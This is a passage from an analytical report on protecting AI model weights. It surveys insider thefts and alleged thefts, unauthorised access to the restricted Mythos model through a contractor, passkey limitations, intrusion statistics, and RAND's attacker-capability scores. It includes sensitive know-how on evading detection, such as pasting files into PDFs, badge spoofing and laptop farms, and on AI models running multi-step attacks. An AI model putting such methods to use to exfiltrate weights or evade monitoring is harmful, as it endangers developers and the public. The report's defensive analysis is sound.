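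The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored with fewer digits than in the original. Quantising makes a model cheaper to run but also easier to steal. Judging by its name, the model has about 70 billion numbers, which would take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 gigabytes at four bits, a common choice. A 35-gigabyte file fits on a USB stick and takes about five minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Mensch said the copy also carried a watermark. If every customer's copy has a different watermark, a developer can work out whose copy leaked, but can't get it back.

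Neither company was guarding these weights very closely. Meta meant to share LLaMA with outsiders, and Mensch described the Mistral model as an old one, based on Meta's Llama 2. We can therefore learn little from the two leaks about how well a company can protect a model it keeps to itself. But they do show that the security of weights depends on the least careful organisation that holds a copy.

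No comparable leak of a leading company's unreleased weights appears to have become public between then and December 2026. This offers limited reassurance, since we know about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because someone posted the weights publicly, while a competitor or government that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an employee of a large AI developer didn't involve model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. His work on software that helped graphics chips run machine learning efficiently gave him access to confidential designs for the data centres where Google trains its models.

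According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 of Google's files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because a tool that scans outgoing traffic for known files would be unlikely to match a new PDF of pasted text.

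The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than two thousand pages. Such designs could help someone build the machines to train or run a model, but they don't contain a model.

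Google required two-factor authentication for every employee's work account and identified each device before letting it join the network. It limited access to the information Ding stole to employees whose work related to it. It also logged file transfers and gathered badge records and login locations in a database that software and human analysts checked for suspicious patterns. Ding had an approved laptop, a valid second factor and a job that required the files, so a passkey would have let him in too.

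Google first caught Ding uploading on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he only wanted evidence of his own work and didn't intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

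Three days after that, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. The records had apparently been there all along, so Google could have found these uploads three weeks sooner if it had searched on 8 December, when it already knew about one improper upload.

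Investigators also checked footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. Google's system was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and login were used in different places, but the indictment doesn't mention one for Ding.

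A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. The ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no sign that any of his colleagues in China had ties to the government.

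On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

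The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble theft can go unnoticed for 19 months, a skilled one might go unnoticed for longer. But Ding was moving documents. A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, and uploading it would stand out far more than uploading 500 PDFs over a year. Someone stealing weights would need a way to transfer more data, a smaller copy of the weights, or enough time to move them in small pieces.

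### Allegations at xAI and OpenAI

Two newer cases haven't ended in a verdict, so what follows about the employees is allegation.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company describes him as one of its first 20 or so engineers, with access to components across its whole technology. It alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI and signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. By then 17 days had passed and he had left the company.

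xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement. Li denies wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the separate case that gave that article its title, a judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to reveal anything, and OpenAI says that he never worked there. The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but its account of the copying describes the files only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies."

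Deleting logs on the laptop evidently didn't remove those the security software had kept. xAI described the software as "designed to detect and prevent" theft, but it apparently didn't prevent this one, and its logs helped only once someone read them.

In the other case, which didn't involve a computer account, OpenAI discovered an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to work out where the device came from, concluded that one of its engineers had planted it, dismissed him and went to the FBI. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting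 conversations or trying to. Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) describes a court filing about his travel plans, and Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that he has to remain in custody.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted with the recordings. A recorder in that room could capture discussion of where a company keeps its weights, who can export them and which safeguards are behind schedule. That information would help someone plan a theft by another route.

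### Using Mythos Preview without copying it

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes access as restricted to partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

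Members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they used the credentials of a forum member who works for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from another vendor, Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

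The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights. The group could send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer does, but the model stayed on servers the group didn't control. Anthropic could therefore shut the group out by closing the account, changing the credentials or moving the model. It would first have to notice the group, though, and the access still worked when Fortune wrote about it on 23 April.

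The Next Web reports that the contractor's employee appears to have helped the group get in, at least in part. If so, nobody had to trick him, and this was not the kind of stolen login that passkeys might have prevented. Phishing resistance protects a user from an impostor, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to let someone else in.

### When the company hires an impostor

In all of these cases, the employer knew whom it had hired, but US prosecutors have brought a series of cases involving North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under other people's names.

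One of the largest of these schemes involved Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, whom a federal court sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025. The workers had used stolen American identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The employers sent work laptops to Chapman's home, believing the new employees lived there. She kept the laptops running, and the workers operated them from abroad, so their connections seemed to come from Arizona. Investigators call such a house a laptop farm. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

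A federal indictment in Massachusetts, which the Justice Department announced in June 2025, alleges a similar scheme involving more than 100 companies. The hosts allegedly attached small devices that let someone control a laptop's keyboard, mouse and screen remotely. A company's security software may have trouble telling such a device from an ordinary keyboard. According to prosecutors, a worker in this scheme accessed export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

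Suppose Mara's company hires such a worker. It mails him a security key and sends the PIN separately, as in W3C's example. This protects against a thief who intercepts the parcel, but here both go to the people running the fraud. When the worker needs to log in, the host presses the key for him. Every signature is valid, there is no fake page, and the company's records correctly show the same key in use each morning. As the FIDO Alliance warns, a key starts out no stronger than the identity check at registration.

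Better hiring checks can help a lot. If new employees have to collect their key in person and show identification to someone who has interviewed them on video, a worker who can't travel to the office will fail the check. The company could also require people with access to the weights to work on site. Neither measure would stop a government that sends a qualified engineer under her own name. The North Korean workers in these cases mostly seem to have wanted salaries from as many employers as possible, but a government that wanted one model's weights could spend years getting one person into the right team.

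### Why insiders help a thief

Security staff often sort insiders by motive, because motive affects which defences work. A malicious insider steals on his own initiative. A recruited insider steals for an outsider who offers money, a job or a cause, and who may tell him what to take. A coerced insider acts under a threat, for example to relatives in another country. A careless insider unintentionally makes a theft possible, as the CircleCI engineer may have done by installing a fake media player.

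Insiders don't always fit neatly into one category. Ding started uploading files in May 2022, and in June the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Even after a trial, it isn't obvious whether he was already stealing for himself or because somebody was courting him. The colleague who scanned his badge for him probably thought of it as a small favour, but it helped Ding hide his trip.

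Fear of punishment may deter a malicious insider, though less so if he has already arranged to leave the country. It doesn't deter a careless one, who doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. A rule that no one can export weights without a second person protects a coerced engineer as well as the company, since there is less point in threatening someone who can't comply. Vetting at hiring is most likely to catch impostors and least likely to catch people whose circumstances change later. Ding had worked at Google for three years when he began the uploads, and xAI says it ran background checks too.

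These motives make no difference to the systems that guard the weights, nor does it matter whether the employee is the one acting. Someone who controls Mara's laptop while she is logged in passes the same checks as she does, so he can read the same files and start the same jobs. He may be worse at it than she would be, because he doesn't know which folder holds the latest model and can't answer when a colleague asks her about a strange job. But he can use malware to watch her work for weeks and learn. A company that wants to know how many people could steal its weights therefore has to count everyone with access and everyone who might get control of one of their machines.

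A rough calculation shows why that number matters. Let *n* employees have access, and let each have the same independent chance *p* in a year of stealing the weights or losing control of a device to somebody who will. The chance of at least one such event is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 300 employees with access had a 0.5% chance of being the source of a leak or theft, a figure invented for this example, the chance of at least one incident would be about 78%. Halving each employee's risk through stronger login would still leave it at about 53%, and even that is generous because many of the risks have nothing to do with login. Cutting the number of employees with access to 40, with no change to login, would lower it to 18%. These calculations assume that employees' risks are equal and independent, which probably understates the danger, because someone recruiting an insider would look for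 an engineer who is in debt or resents a manager rather than choose one at random.

### What a strong login still contributes

A passkey can't stop an insider from using his own access, but it can keep him from using someone else's. An engineer who has watched a colleague type her password, or found it in a shared document, can log in as her and take files that his own account can't open. If she uses a security key instead, he needs both the key and her PIN. This confines a dishonest employee to his own permissions, which makes narrow permissions more effective.

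Phishing-resistant authentication also discourages account sharing. A team can share a password in a chat message and lose track of who has it within a few months, but a hardware key can be in only one place at a time. The contractor in the Mythos case, if he did help, could easily have shared a password. With a hardware key, he would have had to press it for the others or give them a session that was already open. Synced passkeys discourage sharing less because some password managers let users share them.

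The third benefit is attribution, meaning evidence of who did what. If someone exports a model after logging in with Mara's password, she can plausibly say she was phished. If the login used her security key, that explanation mostly disappears. The remaining explanations are that she did it, someone else had her key and PIN, or someone was working through her laptop or had stolen her session. Investigators can check each of these. The prospect of being identified may also deter an engineer who hasn't fully decided to take the weights.

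Login records can implicate an innocent employee, though. The laboratory attacks showed that malware can get people to touch a security key for a login they never meant to approve, and an employer may trust the resulting log too much because the login method is so strong. Before accusing anyone, investigators need evidence from the device itself and ideally from outside the computer, such as the camera footage that revealed Ding's borrowed badge.

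### What vetting and monitoring cost

Login checks can't distinguish an honest engineer from a dishonest one, so companies monitor their staff. Google kept records of badges, logins and file transfers, and automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, such as China and Iran. The travel restriction is a sensible precaution against theft, but it also means that employees visiting family in those countries can do less work than colleagues visiting family in the United States.

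Investigations can reach much further into private life. xAI's employment agreement requires staff who have stored confidential information on their own devices to let the company check that they have deleted it. By xAI's account, Li at one point let the company hold two personal laptops and his phone. He then signed an authorization for experts to copy everything in his accounts and on his devices, including personal data, and search it for the company's information. xAI had a specific reason to suspect him, but most people who come under suspicion will be innocent.

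If one of a company's 3,000 employees is stealing, a monitoring tool that catches every thief but wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each month would give security staff about 31 people to investigate, 30 of them innocent. If each investigation means taking away a laptop and reading private messages, the company will soon anger many of its engineers. If the security team gets used to false alarms and starts dismissing alerts without investigating, it may dismiss the alert about the thief too.

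Singling out employees from a few countries would put many honest researchers under suspicion, and some of the best would go elsewhere. It would also miss people like Chapman, an American who helped North Koreans. A company might be tempted to do it anyway, because Ding is a Chinese national and the engineer charged in the OpenAI case is a Saudi national.

Losing employees' trust also weakens security. An engineer who has just run a suspicious program can help most by reporting it within minutes, but she is less likely to do so if she expects an interrogation. People who feel watched may move their conversations and even their work to private devices, where the company can't see them. A system that records whom everyone talks to could also help a company find an employee who had raised safety concerns outside the company, which would discourage others from speaking up.

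Much of this burden comes from watching 3,000 people when only a few dozen can reach the weights. A company could record every read of the weights and every large transfer out of the systems that hold them, without monitoring most employees' messages or travel. An egress limit is even less intrusive, because it restricts data transfers without judging anyone's character. Stricter measures, such as repeated background checks and questions about outside jobs, could then apply only to the small group with access, who would know about them before accepting the role. Such questions might have revealed Ding's second career, although he could have lied, as he did to the investigator.

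Even a company that does all this has to decide how much insider risk to accept, and some companies exclude part of that risk from their commitments. Anthropic, for example, does not count some insiders among the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop.

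## What intrusion statistics show about where attackers go

How much insider risk a company should accept depends partly on how often attackers use insiders rather than other routes. In two of the best-known yearly reports on how intruders get in, by Mandiant and Verizon, stolen credentials account for a smaller share of intrusions than a year earlier. Strong login may have pushed attackers to other routes, or it may have stopped some attackers while the rest carried on as before. The published percentages would look almost the same in either case.

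### What strong login prevents

The best-known measurements of the benefit of stronger authentication date from 2019, when Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki of Google reported on attempts to hijack Google accounts. A code sent by text message stopped all automated attempts, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 90% of targeted attacks. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

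Blocking 76% of attempts is poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56). Security keys do much better against repeated phishing because every fake page fails for the same reason, however many the attacker tries.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, cut the risk of a takeover by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. These estimates include weaker methods such as text-message codes. In *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Microsoft similarly stated that multi-factor login can block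 over 99% of identity-based attacks.

These are percentages of attacks on accounts, not of all intrusions. If half of a company's intruders come in through software flaws, blocking 99% of account attacks does not stop that half.

### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigates break-ins for companies. Its report *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The report's percentages for entry routes cover only the investigations where Mandiant could identify the route. SecurityWeek also gives Mandiant's figures for compromises of cloud services, which are very different.

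| How the intruder got in | All investigations | Cloud compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |

Phishing-resistant login is most relevant to the two kinds of phishing and to stolen credentials, which together make up 26% of all investigations but 54% of cloud compromises. Passkeys would not have stopped all of these intrusions, because some callers persuaded help desks to reset accounts and some phishing emails carried malware instead of a link to a fake login page. But passkeys might have stopped some of the intrusions in another category, 10% of all investigations, where the intruder used access that a different intruder had obtained earlier, possibly with a stolen password.

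The cloud column matches AI companies' situation more closely, since they keep weights in rented data centres, but it may not show how a spy would try to steal those weights. SecurityWeek attributes much of the voice phishing to the criminal groups ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, and a spy might choose a different route.

Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in the last year. Insider cases rose from 5% to 6%. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers, but Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials.

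Mandiant has no separate category for stolen session tokens. It would probably count a token that malware took from a laptop as a stolen credential, and one that an intruder took from a vendor as a third-party compromise. Its figures therefore can't show whether token theft is growing, even though it is one of the routes that strong login should make more attractive to attackers.

### Verizon's pooled data

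The US telecommunications company Verizon (2026) publishes a yearly breach report. It draws on Verizon's own data and data from incident responders, police and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

Exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% of breaches and became the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse fell to 13%, but Security Point Break (2026) points out that part of this fall came about because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Pretexting is deceiving someone with an invented story, such as a caller's claim to be an employee who has lost a phone.

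The sample also grew. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* notes that the previous edition had only 12,195 confirmed breaches. If the 13% applies to the whole new sample, it represents about 2,860 breaches, which is equal to 23% of the previous edition's total. The number of breaches involving credential abuse may therefore not have fallen. Some of the experts quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* warned against treating credential abuse as a secondary concern.

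Verizon finds third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, while Mandiant attributes 5% of intrusions to third parties. The two figures measure different things, because Mandiant assigns each intrusion only one initial route. Verizon's third-party category must overlap with its others, since it also finds human involvement in 62% of breaches and exploited flaws in 31%, and the three add up to 141%.

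### Microsoft's figures, and who benefits from them

Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) compares July 2025 to June 2026 with the previous twelve months. According to a news article on the report (Coker, 2026), phishing rose from 7% to 23% of incidents, and exploitation of public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. Social engineering, apparently meaning other kinds of deception, fell from 15% to 7%.

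Phishing more than tripled in Microsoft's data, while email phishing fell by more than half in Mandiant's. The periods overlap only partly and the two companies have different customers, but it is hard to conclude from these figures that attackers in general are giving up on phishing.

Microsoft's figures also differ between editions. Its 2025 report attributed 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering, based on its incident response team's cases. The new report's figures for the same twelve months add up to 22%, based on telemetry, the data Microsoft's products send back. Anyone who compared the old report's 28% with the new report's 30% total would see almost no change, although Microsoft's own comparison shows an increase of eight percentage points.

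All of these publishers sell security products or services. Google sells Mandiant's investigations, and Microsoft sells an identity provider and the AI-based defences that it advises companies to buy. Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with data on them, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. A company can choose definitions that make the problem it solves look large without inventing any numbers. Palo Alto Networks reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its Unit 42 team's investigations. That is ten times Mandiant's share for stolen credentials, but a "material role" could include an account with too many permissions that an intruder used only after breaking in another way.

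### Why percentages can't show displacement

Displacement means attackers change their method because someone has blocked their earlier one. It is hard to find in these reports, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose a group of companies suffers 1,000 intrusions in a year, of which 400 begin with phishing and 600 begin some other way. The companies then adopt passkeys and disable weaker login methods, which blocks 99% of the phishing. The next year, they suffer 604 intrusions, 4 from phishing and 600 from other routes. The share from other routes has risen from 60% to 99.3%, though no attacker has changed method.

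Now suppose some of the 396 blocked attackers do find another way in, and call that fraction *d*. The share of intrusions that begin without phishing is

$$S(d)=\frac{600+396d}{604+396d}$$

| Blocked attackers who get in another way | Total intrusions | Share of other routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 99.3% |
| A quarter | 703 | 99.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 99.6% |

The passkeys prevented 396 intrusions overall in the first row and none in the last, but the share differs between the two rows by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in any of the yearly reports. The total number of intrusions would distinguish the two cases, but a publisher's total also depends on how many companies hired it or sent it data. Verizon's total nearly doubled in a year.

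Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* presents Mandiant's statistics as showing how attackers are changing their approach "to bypass modern security controls." That may well explain the move from email to voice phishing, since a live caller can talk a victim through a login prompt, but the percentages alone aren't enough to establish the attackers' motive.

### Who would switch

Whether a blocked attacker switches to another route depends on the cost of the next-cheapest one and the value of what he wants. Suppose a phishing attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in ten, so each success costs $10,000 on average, while breaking in through a software flaw costs $40,000 per success. If passkeys cut phishing's success rate to one in a thousand, each successful phishing attack costs $1 million on average.

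A criminal who expects to make $30,000 from a typical victim won't pay $40,000 to exploit a flaw. He will give up or, more likely, phish a company without passkeys. A thief who values a model's weights at $50 million would readily pay the $40,000. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why passkeys could push few ordinary criminals to other methods but nearly all of the attackers a company guarding weights fears most.

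Rosendahl and Pereira, who write for the security group Cisco Talos, expected attackers to respond to passkeys by stealing sessions after login and by exploiting weak enrolment and recovery. They thought groups that specialise in phishing might distribute malware through the same emails and messages. They also expected criminals to pay more for flaws in web applications. Their forecast broadly agrees with the FIDO Alliance's, but they acknowledged that the changes might never happen.

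### Looking for attackers who changed method

A good test of displacement would follow the same attackers and targets before and after the targets adopted passkeys. It would count attempts by every route, including failed ones. It would also need a comparison group of similar companies without passkeys, because some routes may be growing everywhere. If *O* is the number of intrusions that don't begin at the login page, the estimate of displacement is

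$$D=(O_{\text{after}}-O_{\text{before}})_{\text{adopters}}-(O_{\text{after}}-O_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}$$

For example, if these intrusions rose from 60 to 90 among the adopters and from 60 to 80 in an equally large comparison group, displacement would explain about 10 of the 30 extra intrusions. Phishing in the comparison group would also be worth watching, since a rise could mean that criminals had moved to easier victims.

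Published investigations of particular groups are less systematic. Scattered Spider has called help desks to ask them to change multi-factor settings. Those calls would be pointless if victims used only passwords, so they look like a response to stronger login in general. Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026), in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*, describe attackers who use the introduction of passkeys as a lure.

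Other groups kept phishing or switched to it. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports that after the phishing service Tycoon2FA was disrupted, its operators changed their hosting providers and how they registered domains, and partly recovered. In the same quarter, in early 2026, Microsoft saw device code phishing only as an emerging technique, though it is one of the obvious ways around a passkey. Storm-0558 turned to phishing only after Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key it had been using.

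None of these cases includes a comparison of a group's behaviour before and after its target adopted passkeys, so they show that attackers adapt but not how often passkeys are the reason. Better evidence may soon come from Microsoft, which made passkeys the default login method in Entra ID in 2026, too late to affect most of the data in the latest reports. Microsoft is well placed to make the comparison because it is the identity provider for many organisations, can see which accounts use passkeys and when, and investigates many of the intrusions that follow.

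The rise in exploited flaws also has a simpler explanation. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame it mainly on companies falling behind with patching (installing security fixes), and less on AI. Tenable notes that the median time to patch has grown from 32 days the year before. Under these conditions, attackers would use unpatched flaws more often even if nobody had adopted passkeys.

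### How AI changes the cost of the other routes

Verizon's data predate the latest AI models, and Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. More recent evidence suggests that AI is making some ways of getting around the login much easier.

In a November summary of its latest report, Microsoft (2026) puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack at under 24 hours. A company that takes a month to install a fix is therefore exposed for most of that month. The number of flaws is also growing. The online introduction to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 newly published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

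AI models can also link many steps into one attack. In a test described in Microsoft's summary, Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that the models could have escaped notice. In a similar simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed an attack that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Models with freely downloadable weights were about seven months behind the closed models at running such attacks, which gives defenders little time to prepare.

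Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Better exploitation would immediately help a thief who has a list of known but unpatched flaws. It would help less against a well-patched target, where the thief first has to find a flaw that nobody else knows about.

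CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones it saw. Microsoft similarly found that AI ran few intrusions and that humans still directed most of the complex ones in its data.

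Suppose AI cuts the cost of exploiting a flaw from $40,000 to $10,000 per success. A criminal who hoped to make $30,000 would then have a reason to try it. If this happened just as companies adopted passkeys, exploits would rise and phishing would fall, and the yearly reports would make it look as though passkeys had pushed attackers from phishing to exploits. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare these companies with ones that hadn't adopted passkeys.

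AI also affects routes other than exploits. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity that took over AI command-line tools already installed on developers' computers and used them to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants were installed nearly 900,000 times and copied chats that often contained code and credentials.

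AI helps attackers far less with moving the weights out. Palo Alto Networks reports that the fastest attackers sent out stolen data four times as quickly in 2025 as before, but the size of the weights, the speed of the connection and any egress limit still constrain a thief, even one with a better AI model.

### Why covert state theft is mostly missing

These reports cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, so they probably underrepresent espionage. Many criminals reveal themselves to demand a ransom, which spies don't do. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note.

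Suppose 900 of 1,000 intrusions are criminal and 100 are espionage, and victims discover 90% of the criminal intrusions but only 20% of the espionage. The statistics would contain 810 criminal cases and 20 espionage cases, so espionage would make up 2.4% of recorded cases when its true share was 10%. In its 2025 report, Microsoft's incident response team put espionage at 4% of attacks with a known motive. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so that figure can't be corrected for undiscovered intrusions.

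The mix of customers also affects the statistics. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) notes that only large organisations can afford Microsoft's incident response team, and that espionage would be far more common among defence contractors and close to zero in retail. A company with valuable weights is probably more like a defence contractor than the average customer, but there are too few such companies to produce useful statistics about them alone.

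In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time from the first sign of the intruder to discovery was 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. The espionage figure is probably too low, because undiscovered intruders aren't in the sample. Long intrusions are also harder to trace to their beginning, since companies delete old logs. Mandiant calculates each entry route's share only from cases where the route is known, so the percentages may underrepresent spies even among the intrusions it investigated.

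Individual espionage cases are more informative than the percentages. Mandiant describes how UNC5221, a group it links to China, broke into an online software provider. The group then used a service principal, an account that programs use in Microsoft's cloud, to reach two of the provider's customers, a US law organisation and a US government body. There it searched for files on national security and international trade. Stronger staff logins at the two customers would not have closed this route. Mandiant saw other state-linked groups reach their targets through service providers.

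## Expert estimates of what each class of attacker can do

Covert theft by states is mostly missing from intrusion statistics, so the best substitute is the judgement of people who work on such threats. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study cited earlier for its figures on training costs, collects such judgements about the theft of weights. It lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and estimates how likely each of five classes of attacker is to succeed with each one. Strong login is directly relevant to about three of the 38.

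### How RAND arrived at its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry and two who specialise in insider threats.

The researchers chose attack vectors by looking for real attacks that had used each method. They also included methods that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts attested that secret cases existed.

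The experts first proposed scores, then commented on RAND's drafts, and then discussed the scores in person at workshops. Most commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore RAND's estimates of the central opinion, not averages. RAND also overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. A score may rest on a few people's views, and the table gives no ranges, so a difference of one point between two vectors means little.

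### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues rank attacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
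| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Insiders have far less money and skill than crime syndicates, but they start with access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. OC4 operations are routine for the leading states, which can each run more than 100 of them a year. Only a handful of operations reach OC5.

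The classes date from 2024 and measure effort by the number of people involved. AI agents now do some of that work, and the intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent. One professional with $10,000 can therefore probably attempt more than the description of OC2 suggests.

### What the scores show

The table shows the scores that Nevo and colleagues give for login attacks, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence (spying that works through people). A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Where a row covers more than one attack vector, those vectors have identical scores.

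| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Stealing a secret that access control depends on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Supply chain: services and equipment; outside code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
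| Bribery; extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate; gaining leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Social engineering, manipulating people into helping, is one of the few attack methods that already work for amateurs. The researchers cite a $400-a-month phishing service that got past ordinary second factors.

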